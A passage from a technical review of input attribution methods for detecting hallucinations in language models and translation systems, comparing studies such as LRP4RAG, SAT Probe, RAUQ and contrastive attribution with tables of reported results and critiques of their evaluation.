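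Snyder, Moisescu and Zafar (2023), in *On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering*, expected attributions to be concentrated when a model answers correctly and spread out when it hallucinates. When Falcon-40B correctly answered that the resort town of Sliema is on the Mediterranean island of Malta, the attributions were concentrated on "town" and "island" in the question. When it named the wrong Scottish hero in answer to another question, they were spread across the question. Their detector gave the whole attribution map for the first answer token to a small neural network, rather than reducing the map to its entropy. Tang and colleagues used the entropies of the source and of the model's own earlier tokens, along with measures of how the attributions change during generation.

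Both features vary for reasons unrelated to hallucination. The maximum entropy is 1.10 for three source tokens but 5.70 for 300, so a detector could end up measuring the length of the source. Dividing the entropy by its maximum reduces this problem. Both features also change with a word's position in the output. Voita and colleagues compared sentences of equal length and found that the source's share fell as a translation went on, while the entropy of the source attributions rose until about two-thirds of the way through and then fell. A detector that didn't correct for position would tend to flag later words.

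An attribution map can also be concentrated when the answer is wrong. In the ultrasound example from RAGTruth, the model took the wrong range of weeks from the source, so the attribution would probably be concentrated on that range.

### Do the scores show what the model used?

Researchers call an attribution faithful if it reflects what the model relied on, which is separate from whether an answer is faithful to its source. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for a faithful attribution. The scores must predict what happens when the input changes, and the changed input must be of a kind the model saw in training. It argues that gradient methods fail the first condition because they measure only tiny changes, and that methods that remove tokens fail the second.

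The second condition also makes attribution methods hard to test. An obvious test is to delete the highest-scoring tokens and see whether the output changes, but the model may be reacting to broken text rather than to lost information. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, tried to avoid this by replacing the tokens with fluent text:

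1. Gemma-2b, a small language model, classifies a text. SST-2 and IMDB contain positive and negative film reviews, and AG-News contains news stories on four topics.
2. An attribution method ranks the tokens by how much they favoured the chosen label over the second most likely one.
3. A second model, the editor, rewrites the top 10% of the tokens so as to change the label.
4. If the label stays the same, the editor rewrites another 10%, up to a limit of 50%.

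A more faithful method should need fewer changes, because it identifies the important tokens first. The table shows the average percentage of tokens masked for rewriting across three editors, using 200 texts from each dataset. It compares a Gemma-2b fine-tuned on each task with the ordinary instruction-tuned version.

| | SST-2, fine-tuned | IMDB, fine-tuned | AG-News, fine-tuned | SST-2, instruct | IMDB, instruct | AG-News, instruct |
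|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (sum of sizes) | 34 | 31 | 44 | 41 | 43 | 44 |
| Gradient norm (Euclidean) | 34 | 31 | 44 | 41 | 43 | 44 |
| Input-times-gradient | 41 | 36 | 43 | 43 | 42 | 43 |
| Erasure | 35 | 33 | 43 | 41 | 43 | 43 |
| Integrated gradients | 45 | 43 | 45 | 45 | 44 | 43 |
| KernelSHAP | 45 | 44 | 45 | 44 | 44 | 43 |
| Random order | 45 | 43 | 45 | 45 | 46 | 43 |

(KernelSHAP removes random groups of tokens and fits a linear formula to the results.)

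For the fine-tuned model, gradient norms and erasure were clearly better than random on the film reviews, and input-times-gradient was somewhat better. For the instruction-tuned model, which is closer to the assistants people use, the best method saved only about four percentage points. No method was clearly better than random on AG-News for that model.

The poor results for integrated gradients are less conclusive. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used only five points on the line, far fewer than Sundararajan and colleagues recommend. For integrated gradients and KernelSHAP, they also rescaled the attributions for the two labels separately before subtracting one from the other. A token that contributed equally to both labels could then get a large score. Only these two methods did no better than random on the fine-tuned model, so the rescaling may be partly responsible. The test also seems to favour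 gradient norms, because it measures whether changing a token can change the output, which is close to what a gradient norm estimates.

Their experiment is good evidence against simple deletion. When they deleted the highest-ranked tokens from SST-2 sentences, 20% to 81% of the results were so improbable under the instruction-tuned model that they fell outside the range containing 99% of the original sentences. With the editors, the figure was 1% to 11%.

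Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, tested larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on classification and on writing answers and biographies. Because an earlier test gave better scores to methods that kept more of the text, they made every method keep the same expected number of tokens. On average, all the methods were better than random at choosing tokens that preserved the output, but mostly when more than half of the tokens remained. Results were worse when they removed the important tokens instead. For one of the two models, input-times-gradient did slightly worse than random scores. Their test sets the removed embeddings to zero, so it has the same problem with unnatural input.

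Nguyen's results are more favourable. In a deletion test, rankings from integrated gradients beat random ones for 91% of the tokens. When the important tokens were put back first, the figure was 78%. The rankings did this even though completeness had failed on that model, which suggests a ranking can be useful even when the individual amounts are inaccurate.

### Why a low score on the source can mislead

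Nguyen's main argument is that an attribution score has no fixed meaning until a researcher specifies an "attribution contract" with five parts: the output score, what stays fixed, which output the attribution is meant to explain, how the model generates text, and which inputs can receive attribution.

His example is a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every earlier token can receive attribution, most of the attribution for "noir" goes to "Le chien est", because those words make an adjective likely. If the French words stay in the input but can't receive attribution, "black" gets the highest score. Both results are correct, but only the second shows which English word "noir" translates.

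A misleading passage in a source document may have contributed to a false word in a summary even when the source has low attribution scores and the summary's earlier words have high ones. The scores show which tokens helped to predict the next one. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for concluding from such scores that the source played no part and the model made the word up from its own text.

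In this name, "self" refers to the model's own earlier tokens. More often, "self-attribution" means attribution computed with the model that generated the text, while cross-model attribution uses a different model that reads the same prompt and text. The fallacy can occur with either method.

Nguyen measured how much attribution the earlier tokens receive in OLMoE's answers to the 120 questions:

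| Part of the input | Share of attribution |
|---|---|
| The model's own earlier tokens | 29% |
| The question | 25% |
| General instructions to the model | 10% |
| Formatting markers | 36% |

The largest share of attribution went to markers that carry no content, especially the one that opens the text. When Nguyen excluded the model's own tokens, only about 56% of the five highest-ranked prompt tokens stayed the same on average. These answers came from one model and had at most 16 tokens, so the model's own tokens could receive quite a different share in a long summary.

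A token can be copied correctly from a source document even when little of its attribution falls on that document. Suppose the document says that Ellingsworth designed a bridge, and the model copies the name as "Ell", "ings" and "worth". The first token has to come from the document. By the third, "Ellings" may be enough to predict the rest, so the attribution could fall mostly on the model's own tokens. A detector that flagged every token with low attribution to the source would then mark "worth" as a hallucination. Excluding the model's own tokens from the third step wouldn't fully solve this, because the document's main influence came at the first step. Adding up the attributions for the whole name would include that influence.

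## Do attributions differ between hallucinated and correct text?

In machine translation, attributions differ between hallucinated and correct text, at least for the worst errors. The evidence is weaker for answers based on retrieved documents and almost nonexistent for facts that a model recalls from memory. Many detectors combine attribution with other signals, so it is often hard to tell how much attribution contributes.

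### Machine translation

Researchers first compared attributions for hallucinated and correct text in translation, where every part of the output should depend on some part of the source sentence. The models were small networks trained only to translate, so these results are now mainly of historical interest.

Voita and colleagues had suggested that a hallucinating translation model relies too little on the source and too much on its own earlier words. But they had tested this by making the model continue from unrelated text, not on errors that it made by itself. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, tested it on real errors:

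1. Take 50,000 English sentences and damage them slightly, by deleting letters, capitalising words or inserting a random token at the start.
2. Translate the original and damaged versions into Chinese. Keep the pairs in which the original got a reasonable translation and the damaged version got a completely different one. There were 2,200 such pairs.
3. Use layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to compare what each translation depended on.

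The source's share of the attribution was slightly higher in hallucinations, by about 0.1, the opposite of what Voita and colleagues had predicted. The way attribution was spread over the source did distinguish hallucinations from correct translations. In hallucinations, it fell on a few source tokens, mostly near the start of the sentence, and hardly changed from one output word to the next, whereas in correct translations it moved through the source as the translation went on.

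Xu and colleagues used these patterns to train a neural network with fewer than 400 parameters on about 1,000 artificial examples. They tested it on 831 translations of undamaged sentences. Bilingual annotators had marked 300 of these translations as "detached", meaning that large parts had nothing to do with the source. The table compares the network's AUROC with those of other detectors.

| | German to English | English to Chinese |
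|---|---|---|
| LRP patterns | 0.914 | 0.965 |
| The same patterns, from attention weights | 0.701 | 0.686 |
| The translation model's own probability | 0.377 | 0.498 |
| LASER, which compares the meanings of source and translation | 0.895 | 0.753 |
| XLM-R, a language model trained on 300,000 artificial examples | 0.456 | 0.933 |

The lack of movement was the most useful pattern. Removing it lowered the AUROC to 0.77 and 0.80, while removing the attribution's position in the source made almost no difference. Probability did badly because the model gave low probabilities to correct translations with rare words and high ones to hallucinations made of common words.

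Most of the LRP detector's false alarms were garbled translations whose phrases still matched the source, and incomplete translations were the next most common. The detector also performed poorly when hallucinations were rare. Xu and colleagues ran it on 10,000 news sentences and checked the 20 translations with the highest scores, of which 9 were hallucinations. Precision rose to 89% when they counted only translations that LASER also flagged, but that left only 9 of the 10,000.

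### Concentrated or spread out?

Tang and colleagues reported what looks like the opposite pattern in Romanian-to-English translations. Using integrated gradients, they found that source attributions were more spread out in hallucinations (average entropy 3.91) than in correct translations (3.51).

The two findings are compatible, because Xu and colleagues averaged the attributions over the whole translation before measuring how concentrated they were, while Tang and colleagues measured entropy at each step. Here is an invented example with three source tokens and three output words:

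| | Correct translation | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Attributions for the first word | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |
| Attributions for the second word | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |
| Attributions for the third word | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |
| Average entropy of the three steps | 0.64 | 1.03 |
| Entropy of the averaged attributions | 1.10 | 1.03 |

The hallucination's attribution is more spread out than the correct text's at each step but more concentrated overall, because it stays the same from step to step. A detector that uses "attribution entropy" therefore has to specify whether it averages attributions before or after computing entropy, since the choice can reverse the sign of the effect.

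Tang and colleagues then trained a classifier built from decision trees to label individual tokens, using the entropies and how the attributions changed between steps. It reached an F1 of 0.61. The reference labels were rough because the data had no annotations of hallucinations. Instead, they treated the 567 translations with human quality ratings below 25 out of 100 as hallucinated and the 3,134 rated above 85 as correct. Every token in a low-rated translation, including words like "the", therefore counted as hallucinated.

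The classifier's false alarms included word endings, common words such as "at" and "the", and the year 1945. Tang and colleagues think the model predicted these tokens mainly from the words just before them. Source entropy also overlapped heavily between hallucinated and correct text. If it followed a bell curve in each group, with the reported averages and spreads, source entropy alone would have an AUROC of only about 0.71.

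They also trained the translation model further with a penalty on high source entropy. They then translated the model's output back into Romanian and measured its overlap with the original sentence on a 100-point scale (BLEU). Compared with the same training without it, the penalty raised the score from 10.7 to 24.5 on the hallucinated set. But it also raised the score from 35.3 to 44.9 on sentences that the model had already translated well, so it seems to have improved translation in general rather than specifically reducing hallucinations.

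### Facts recalled from memory

Snyder and colleagues tested attribution on questions that models answered without a source. They used two sizes each of OpenLLaMA, OPT and Falcon, with 7 to 40 billion parameters. One set of questions came from TriviaQA, and three came from a database of facts about capital cities, company founders and birthplaces. Each set had roughly 7,000 to 10,000 questions. They counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer, which agreed with human judgment in 98 of 100 cases.

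For each model and question set, they trained four separate classifiers to predict whether the answer was wrong. Each used one kind of information about the first token of the answer:

- the attribution of each question token, from integrated gradients with 50 points
- the probabilities of all the candidate tokens
- the self-attention scores in the last layer
- the activations of the last layer's fully connected part, which processes each position separately after attention has mixed them

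The table gives the AUROC averaged over the six models, and the range over all 24 combinations of model and question set.

| | TriviaQA | Capitals | Founders | Birthplaces | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.34–0.68 |
| Probabilities | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.59–0.72 |
| Self-attention | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.61–0.81 |
| Activations | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.64–0.80 |

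Attribution was slightly better than guessing on TriviaQA and no better on the other datasets. A classifier given all four kinds of information had AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.75, no better than the separate classifiers. Snyder and colleagues acknowledge that the combined network was larger and harder to train, so these results don't prove that attribution adds nothing.

The results also did not support their hypothesis that attributions are more spread out in hallucinations. On TriviaQA, attribution entropy was slightly higher for wrong answers, but on the other three datasets it was lower on average.

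One reason to be careful with the attribution result is that some of the AUROCs are further below 0.5 than chance would explain. The smaller OPT model scored 0.34 on capitals, whereas with about 2,000 test questions, a detector with no information should score within about 0.03 of 0.5. Reversing every prediction would give 0.66, so the attributions (or perhaps just the number of tokens in the question) contained some information, and the classifier learned to use it the wrong way round. That points to a problem in the training or the data.

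The other is that 96% of the answers began with a line break, so integrated gradients mostly measured which inputs led the model to start a new line, not which led it to name a particular city. The activations at that position can already contain information about the coming answer, but there is no obvious reason the attributions for a line break should. Snyder and colleagues also tried combining all the answer's tokens, and using only the last one, and saw no meaningful improvement, but these were preliminary trials that they describe in one sentence.

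### Why a source might matter

Attribution might work better when there is a source, because the model then has input it ought to use. If a translation of a sentence about elections doesn't depend on the word "elections", something has probably gone wrong.

When a model answers from memory, input attribution can at best detect an indirect sign of hallucination, because it gives no score to the weights, where the fact would be stored. Snyder and colleagues asked Falcon-7B to continue "Tsar Peter I was born in", and it wrote "1984" and went on to describe a graduate of a Croatian university. The correct answer would also have depended on "Tsar Peter I" and "born", so attribution to those words would not show that the model lacked the fact. It might show that a model ignored "Tsar" and responded only to "born in".

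This explanation is plausible, but these experiments don't test it, and they differ in other ways too. The translation errors were severe, while the wrong answers to questions might differ from the right ones by a single name. Xu and colleagues used LRP over a whole translation, and Snyder and colleagues used integrated gradients on one token. A better test would compute the same attributions for one model answering the same questions with and without a passage.

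### Answers from retrieved documents

Two detectors apply LRP to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system finds a document and the model answers from it. Hu, He and colleagues (2024), in *LRP4RAG*, trace each answer token back to the document, which gives a table of relevance scores with one row per answer token and one column per document token. One version of their detector turns the table into a list of features for an ordinary classifier. The other works in four steps:

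1. Keep only the parts of the document with high relevance scores.
2. Ask a language model which parts of the document matter for the question.
3. Compare the two selections with each other and with the answer.
4. Ask a language model for a verdict.

A model may be able to identify the right passage when asked but rely on a different one when it answers. In one example, the model could pick out the passage stating whom the diarist John Evelyn supported in the English Civil War, but its answer depended on other text and was wrong.

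Their detector was 77.2% accurate on RAGTruth and 76.2% accurate on questions with a source text from Dolly-15k, a general instruction dataset. This was 4 to 5 percentage points better than semantic entropy probes, which are small classifiers trained on the generator's activations.

It is unclear how much of this comes from attribution. The second version includes a language model that compares the answer with the evidence, and that model is a capable detector by itself. The first version could be relying on document length, which relevance scores could reveal by being spread over more tokens. In a sample of 2,000 Dolly answers by Qwen2.5-3B, hallucinations generally became more common as the document got longer, reaching about 45% near 2,000 tokens.

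Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, argue that function words add noise to these scores. A word such as "which" depends mostly on the words just before it, whether or not the sentence is true. Their method, SIRG, therefore works with sentences and content words:

1. Split the document and the answer into sentences or similar fragments.
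2. Average the LRP scores over only the content words of each answer fragment, such as nouns, verbs, names and negations.
3. Link the answer fragment to the earlier fragments with the highest scores, which can come from the document or from the answer itself.
4. Give the answer fragment and its linked fragments to a small language model, which judges whether they agree.
5. Flag the answer if the share of bad fragments exceeds a threshold.

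The table shows the reported F1 scores.

| | LRP4RAG | SIRG |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, answers by Llama-7B | 73.5% | 76.6% |
| RAGTruth, answers by Llama-13B | 75.9% | 81.8% |
| Dolly-15k, answers by Qwen2.5-3B | 81.7% | 82.2% |
| Dolly-15k, answers by Qwen2.5-7B | 80.8% | 89.7% |

The two columns may not measure the same thing, because F1 depends on which class counts as positive. Hu, Li and colleagues took some of the other detectors' results from the LRP4RAG paper, and the RAGTruth figures for SelfCheckGPT are arithmetically possible only if hallucinated answers are the positive class. But the recall they report for their own detector rises to 100% as the detector becomes more lenient, and they describe it as recall for correct answers. Since 60% of the Llama-13B answers are correct, calling every answer correct would give an F1 of 75% with correct answers as the positive class, while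 calling every answer hallucinated would give only 57% with hallucinated answers as the positive class. SIRG's six-point lead on that set could come from the change of positive class.

Even if the lead is real, attribution has a narrower role in SIRG than in the translation detectors. It selects the evidence that another model then uses to detect hallucinations. The main experiments vary the number of linked fragments but don't compare LRP with a method that needs less compute, such as choosing fragments by shared words.

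### Does attribution add to uncertainty?

Attribution is useful to a detector that already has the token probabilities only if it provides information they don't. Three methods combine attribution with token probabilities, though all three use attention weights instead of gradients.

*RePPL* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2025) measures how much attributions vary between answers. The model writes ten further answers to a question, and the method calculates how much attention each input token receives in each answer, averaged over layers, heads and output tokens. For each token, it then divides the standard deviation across the ten answers by the mean. A token with mean attention of 0.020 and a standard deviation of 0.005 has a ratio of 0.25, which the method converts into a confidence of 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8. The method averages the negative logarithms of these confidences over all input tokens, then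 multiplies this average by a version of mean surprisal to get the final score. The table shows the AUROC of each part of the score with Qwen2.5-7B.

| | CoQA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in attention | 0.832 | 0.801 | 0.763 | 0.753 |
| Adjusted surprisal | 0.782 | 0.841 | 0.777 | 0.761 |
| Both (RePPL) | 0.835 | 0.846 | 0.800 | 0.781 |

Adding the attention score to surprisal raised the AUROC by between 0.005 and 0.053. The largest gain was on CoQA, where the model answers from a passage, and the smallest was on TriviaQA, where it answers from memory. This fits the idea that attribution needs a source text, but the gain on SQuAD, which also has passages, was slightly smaller than the gain on Natural Questions, which has none.

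The attention score may work largely because it indirectly measures disagreement between the sampled answers, which semantic entropy measures directly. If all ten answers are identical, their attention weights are too and the score is zero, whereas different answers usually have different weights. RePPL beat semantic entropy in this experiment, but the ablation doesn't test whether attention reveals anything when the answers agree. Some labels may also be wrong, because an answer counted as hallucinated if its similarity to the reference fell below 0.9, and extra words could push a correct answer below that threshold.

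Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, train a small extra network, called an "uncertainty head", to judge each claim in a text. It uses the attention that each token gives to the few tokens before it, in every layer and attention head, and the probabilities of the most likely candidate tokens. They train it on biographies that the generator wrote and GPT-4o checked, at a cost of about $100 per model.

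With Mistral-7B, the head had a PR-AUC of 0.66 on new biographies, compared with 0.29 for guessing and 0.36 for perplexity. The best method without training, Claim-Conditioned Probability, had 0.50. On seven other topics, such as films and landmarks, the head scored between 0.34 and 0.56, well above guessing (0.10 to 0.26). The next table shows how the PR-AUC on validation biographies depended on the inputs.

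| Inputs to the head | PR-AUC |
|---|---|
| Activations | 0.582 |
| Activations, attention and probabilities | 0.589 |
| Share of attention on the prompt | 0.609 |
| Attention to the preceding tokens | 0.617 |
| Attention to the preceding tokens, and probabilities | 0.642 |

Adding probabilities to a head that used attention raised its score by 0.025. No head used probabilities alone, so the gain from adding attention to probabilities is unknown. Adding activations made the head worse, apparently because it started to memorise the training data after one to three rounds of training.

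RAUQ offers the most direct comparison, since one setting turns it into perplexity. Hajji and colleagues adapted it for their tests on misleading passages. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* after noticing that a few attention heads usually attend strongly to the previous token, but less so when the model makes an error. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote that Henry VIII was holding a falcon in a portrait (the correct answer was gloves and a dagger), one such head's attention to the previous token dropped sharply at "falcon".

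In each layer, RAUQ picks the head with the highest average attention to the previous token, and the final score is the highest uncertainty among the middle layers. The constant α again balances a token's probability against the attention term. At α = 1 the attention term disappears, and the score ranks answers exactly as perplexity does.

Vazhentsev and colleagues measured how much rejecting the most uncertain answers improves the quality of the rest, on a scale where 0 is random rejection and 1 is perfect. Across four base models on question-answering, summarisation and translation tasks, RAUQ averaged 0.384 and perplexity 0.357. Attention is a weak signal without probabilities. With Llama-3.1-8B, a score based only on the selected heads' attention reached 0.144, compared with 0.413 for RAUQ.

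As in the tests by Hajji and colleagues, part of RAUQ's advantage could come from the length of the answer, because only the first token keeps its full probability as its confidence. For example, if α is 0.2 (the setting for base models), the attention is always 0.5 and every token has a probability of 1, the uncertainty score is 0 for a one-token answer, 0.26 for two tokens and 0.88 for ten, although the model is completely certain each time. If wrong answers tend to be longer, this would help RAUQ detect them. Vazhentsev and colleagues found that removing attention from the formula often made the results much worse, but that also removes the effect of length, so their result doesn't show how much each contributes.

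For instruction-tuned models, RAUQ sets α to 0.9 and uses entropy instead of probability, so attention has a much smaller role in the models people mostly use. Replacing attention with integrated gradients lowered performance by only 0.4% on average, so a more elaborate attribution method gave no benefit here. Most of the errors that received low uncertainty scores from RAUQ were common misconceptions, the kind of confident error that attribution was supposed to help with.

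### Gradients of the weights

*Grad Detect* (Kamat, Blake and Werness, 2026) also uses gradients, but takes them with respect to the model's weights rather than its input. For example, if a model multiplies an input of 2 by its only weight, 3, the gradient is 3 with respect to the input and 2 with respect to the weight. Input attribution uses the gradient with respect to the input to estimate which words in the prompt mattered. *Grad Detect* is not an input attribution method, because the gradient with respect to the weights gives no score to any word.

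The method appends a fixed reply, such as "Sure", to the question and computes how the weights would have to change to make that reply more likely. It compares the direction of this change, layer by layer, with average directions for questions that the model answered correctly, answered wrongly or declined to answer. A small trained network makes the final decision from these comparisons.

On TriviaQA, the method's AUROC was 0.81 to 0.86 across eleven models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, compared with 0.74 to 0.81 for semantic entropy and 0.69 to 0.77 for a classifier trained on the last layer's activations. The gradients don't involve the answer the model wrote, so the method can only predict whether the model will get a question wrong. It can't locate an error in a text, and it would give a right and a wrong answer to the same question the same score.

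The useful signal seems to be spread through the whole model. Kamat and colleagues also state that the last five layers contain over 97% of it, but the first five layers alone kept 96% to 97% of the full accuracy.

### The cost of gradients

Each backward pass covers only one output score, so attribution for a whole answer needs one forward pass to compute the logits and then a backward pass for every output token. Summing the logits first would require only one backward pass, but the result would no longer show which output token depended on which input. Integrated gradients repeats these passes at each point it samples on the line between a baseline input and the real one.

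The table shows the extra work needed to check a 100-token answer. The counts follow from how the methods work, and the last column gives the extra time the papers report from their own tests.

| | Forward passes | Backward passes | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0 | 0 | none |
| RAUQ | 0 | 0 | 0.3% |
| Uncertainty head | 0, plus a small network | 0 | 5% |
| Grad Detect | 1 | 1 | 50% to 100% |
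| Semantic entropy | several more answers | 0 | 450% |
| Input-times-gradient or LRP | 1 | 100 | not reported |
| Integrated gradients, 50 points | at least 50 | 5,000 | not reported |

Hu, Li and colleagues say a main limitation of SIRG is that it needs a backward pass for every token. A backward pass also takes more memory, since the program has to keep the intermediate results of the forward pass.

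Attention weights take much less compute to obtain, but they may still add a little. Fast implementations of attention usually don't store the weights, so Huang and colleagues used a standard implementation that returns them. RAUQ's slowdown could therefore be larger than 0.3% for a system that would otherwise use a fast implementation.

Xu and colleagues reduced the computation LRP needed by cutting source sentences to 40 tokens and tracing contributions through only the ten most recent output tokens. Snyder and colleagues needed 50 backward passes per answer because they computed attributions only for its first token. If a detector computed attributions only for the names and numbers in an answer, and these made up a tenth of the tokens, integrated gradients would need 500 backward passes instead of 5,000.

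## Does it help to confine attribution to chosen words or sources?

An attribution map of a whole prompt is noisy, because much of the score falls on formatting markers, grammar words and the model's own earlier tokens. The first token often scores especially high, because an attention head has to put its weight somewhere, and when there is nothing useful to attend to, much of that weight goes to the first token. This noise may partly explain why Snyder and colleagues found unrestricted attributions little better than guessing.

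A researcher can reduce the noise by choosing in advance which input words, candidate outputs or sources inside the model to measure. This can be called "constrained attribution", but the term has no settled meaning in research on hallucination detection, and the methods that fit it go by other names. Several of these methods detect errors well, but few of the studies compare the same detector with and without the restriction, so it is hard to tell whether the restriction is the reason.

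### Attention to the words that set a condition

Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Satisfies*, treat a question as a set of constraints on the answer. If a user asks for a book by Ernest Hemingway published between 1923 and 1939, the author is one constraint and the dates are another. Their detector, SAT Probe, measures how much attention the model pays to the words that state each constraint. It works as follows:

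1. Take the last token before the answer, $T$, and read how much attention it gives to each token $c$ of the constraint $C$, in every layer $\ell$ and attention head $h$.
2. In each head, keep only the highest of these weights. With the basketball player Kelly Oubre Jr., for example, most of the attention fell on "Oubre" and very little on "Jr."
3. Use logistic regression, trained on answers marked right or wrong, to turn the weights into a probability that the answer satisfies the constraint.

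$$A_C^{\ell,h} = \max_{c\in C} A_{c,T}^{\ell,h} \qquad \hat{P}(\text{satisfied}) = \sigma\left(w^\top A_C + b\right)$$

Here $A_C$ lists the attention weights from all the heads, $w$ and $b$ are the learned weights and constant, and $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. For a question with two constraints, the detector multiplies the two probabilities. If they are 0.9 and 0.4, the answer has a 36% chance of being right, and the second constraint is the likely problem.

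Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on ten datasets with more than 40,000 prompts. The table gives the AUROCs for the largest model. "Both" is a logistic regression that uses the attention weights and the answer's probability.

| | Prompts | SAT Probe | Answer's probability | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball players' birth years | 13,631 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
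| Football teams' founding years | 8,825 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Film directors | 12,197 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Song performers | 2,813 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Mother tongues | 919 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| Citizenship | 958 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Headquarters | 756 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Books by author and date | 1,492 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Nobel winners by birthplace | 1,290 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
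| Words by first and last letter | 1,352 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

Across the three models, SAT Probe beat the answer's probability in 12 of the 30 combinations, tied in one and lost in 17. But its average AUROC was slightly higher (0.78 to 0.79, against 0.76 to 0.78), mainly because it did much better on mother tongues and citizenship. Using both raised the average to between 0.82 and 0.84, so attention seems to contain information that the probability lacks.

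Some of that information is probably how well known the subject is. On the basketball questions, attention weights predicted a player's popularity with a rank correlation of at least 0.65, and models make fewer mistakes about famous people. But popularity alone predicted mistakes with an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.77 on the four datasets where Yuksekgonul and colleagues measured it, so SAT Probe isn't just measuring popularity.

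The comparison also favours SAT Probe because it was trained on labelled answers to the same kind of question, while the answer's probability needs no training. When one probe covered all seven single-constraint datasets, its average AUROC with the largest model fell from 0.80 to 0.74. Yuksekgonul and colleagues didn't test a probe that reads attention to every token, so the results don't show how much restricting the probe to chosen tokens helps.

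SAT Probe uses the model's state just before the answer begins to predict whether the answer will be wrong. With the two smaller models, the first half of the layers was usually enough for this prediction, so a system could stop early and save about half the computing time on answers that would have been wrong. But because the probe uses only the question, it can't mark an error inside a longer text.

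### Why this word and not another?

Contrastive attribution restricts the output. It explains the difference between the logits of two candidates, the token the model wrote and a rival it could have written:

$$\Delta\ell = \ell(\text{written}) - \ell(\text{rival})$$

Suppose a document says that a bridge opened in 1932 and that workers repainted it in 1934. A user asks when the bridge opened, and the model answers 1934. The attributions below are invented, and each year is a single token.

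| Input token | Attribution to "1934" | Attribution to "1932" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "opened" | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| "in" | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| "1932" | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.0 |
| "1934" | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Total | 8.0 | 7.0 | 1.0 |

The ordinary map for "1934" has its highest score on "opened", a word that makes any year likely. Subtraction removes that score and leaves the repainting date as the main cause of the error. The logit difference of 1.0 means that the model gave 1934 about 2.7 times the probability of 1932.

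In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this on failures from standard benchmarks, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. Four language models proposed which token in each output was the first wrong one, and people checked the proposals. The rival token had to put the output back on a correct path, and the logit difference had to exceed 1. Tan and colleagues then computed the attributions with a version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).

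| | IFEval | GAIA2 | MATH | EvalPlus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Following instructions | Acting as an agent | Mathematics | Programming |
| Failures collected | 265 | 300 | 91 | 270 |
| Failures with a usable pair of tokens | 21% | 17% | 41% | 20% |

Most failures never reached the attribution step. On IFEval and GAIA2, about two-thirds of failures had no alternative token that would have corrected the output.

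The maps were informative for many of the remaining failures. In one, the user wanted a Shakespearean itinerary for Japan without commas, and the smaller model wrote a comma rather than "and" after "In the land of thy golden halls". The word "commas" in the instruction counted clearly against writing a comma in the larger Qwen3-4B, but not in the smaller model. Giving too little weight to a relevant word was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks.

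The paper's counts of usable failures outside GAIA2 don't quite agree. The percentages in the table imply about 145, while an appendix gives 57. The input map gave the annotators no clue in 23 of those 57. If a fifth of failures have a usable pair and the map explains 60% of those, it explains about one failure in eight. Mathematical failures were the hardest to explain. In one case, the model had correctly written that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about 1.4, but then chose 0 as the next digit instead of 1. Because the mistake is in the arithmetic, there may be no input word that caused it.

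The people who judged cases "explained" also already knew the answer was wrong. Before discussing their criteria, two annotators agreed on only 47% to 71% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Tan and colleagues didn't show them maps for correct outputs, which might have looked just as suspicious, so the study only addresses diagnosing known errors and reports no detection score.

Restricting the output doesn't remove all the noise. Tan and colleagues still had to exclude the opening token and other special tokens before comparing scores. The attribution method mattered too. In the comma example, plain gradients gave the highest scores to words such as "Japan" and "Shakespearean", while the LRP methods gave more weight to "not allowed" and "commas". In a test on 60 failures, changing the model's wrong choice required masking an average of 1.7 top-ranked tokens with Tan and colleagues' version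 of LRP and 3.7 with gradients.

### Removing the keyword behind a preference

A detector can't require the correct answer as the rival, because finding the correct answer is most of the problem. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses a rival without needing to know which of the two answers is right. In the paper's example, the model has to choose which musician recorded for Warner Bros. Records but was not associated with the All-Stars, Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart. Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, so the answer is Stewart, but the model chooses Clapton, possibly because its training data linked him more strongly with the label.

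Let $y_c$ be the model's chosen answer, $y_a$ the alternative and $\ell(y\mid x)$ the mean log-probability of an answer's tokens given prompt $x$. The effect of a keyword $k$ is the change in the model's preference after the detector replaces the keyword's embeddings with an average embedding:

$$m(x) = \ell(y_c\mid x) - \ell(y_a\mid x) \qquad u_k = m(x) - m(x\setminus k)$$

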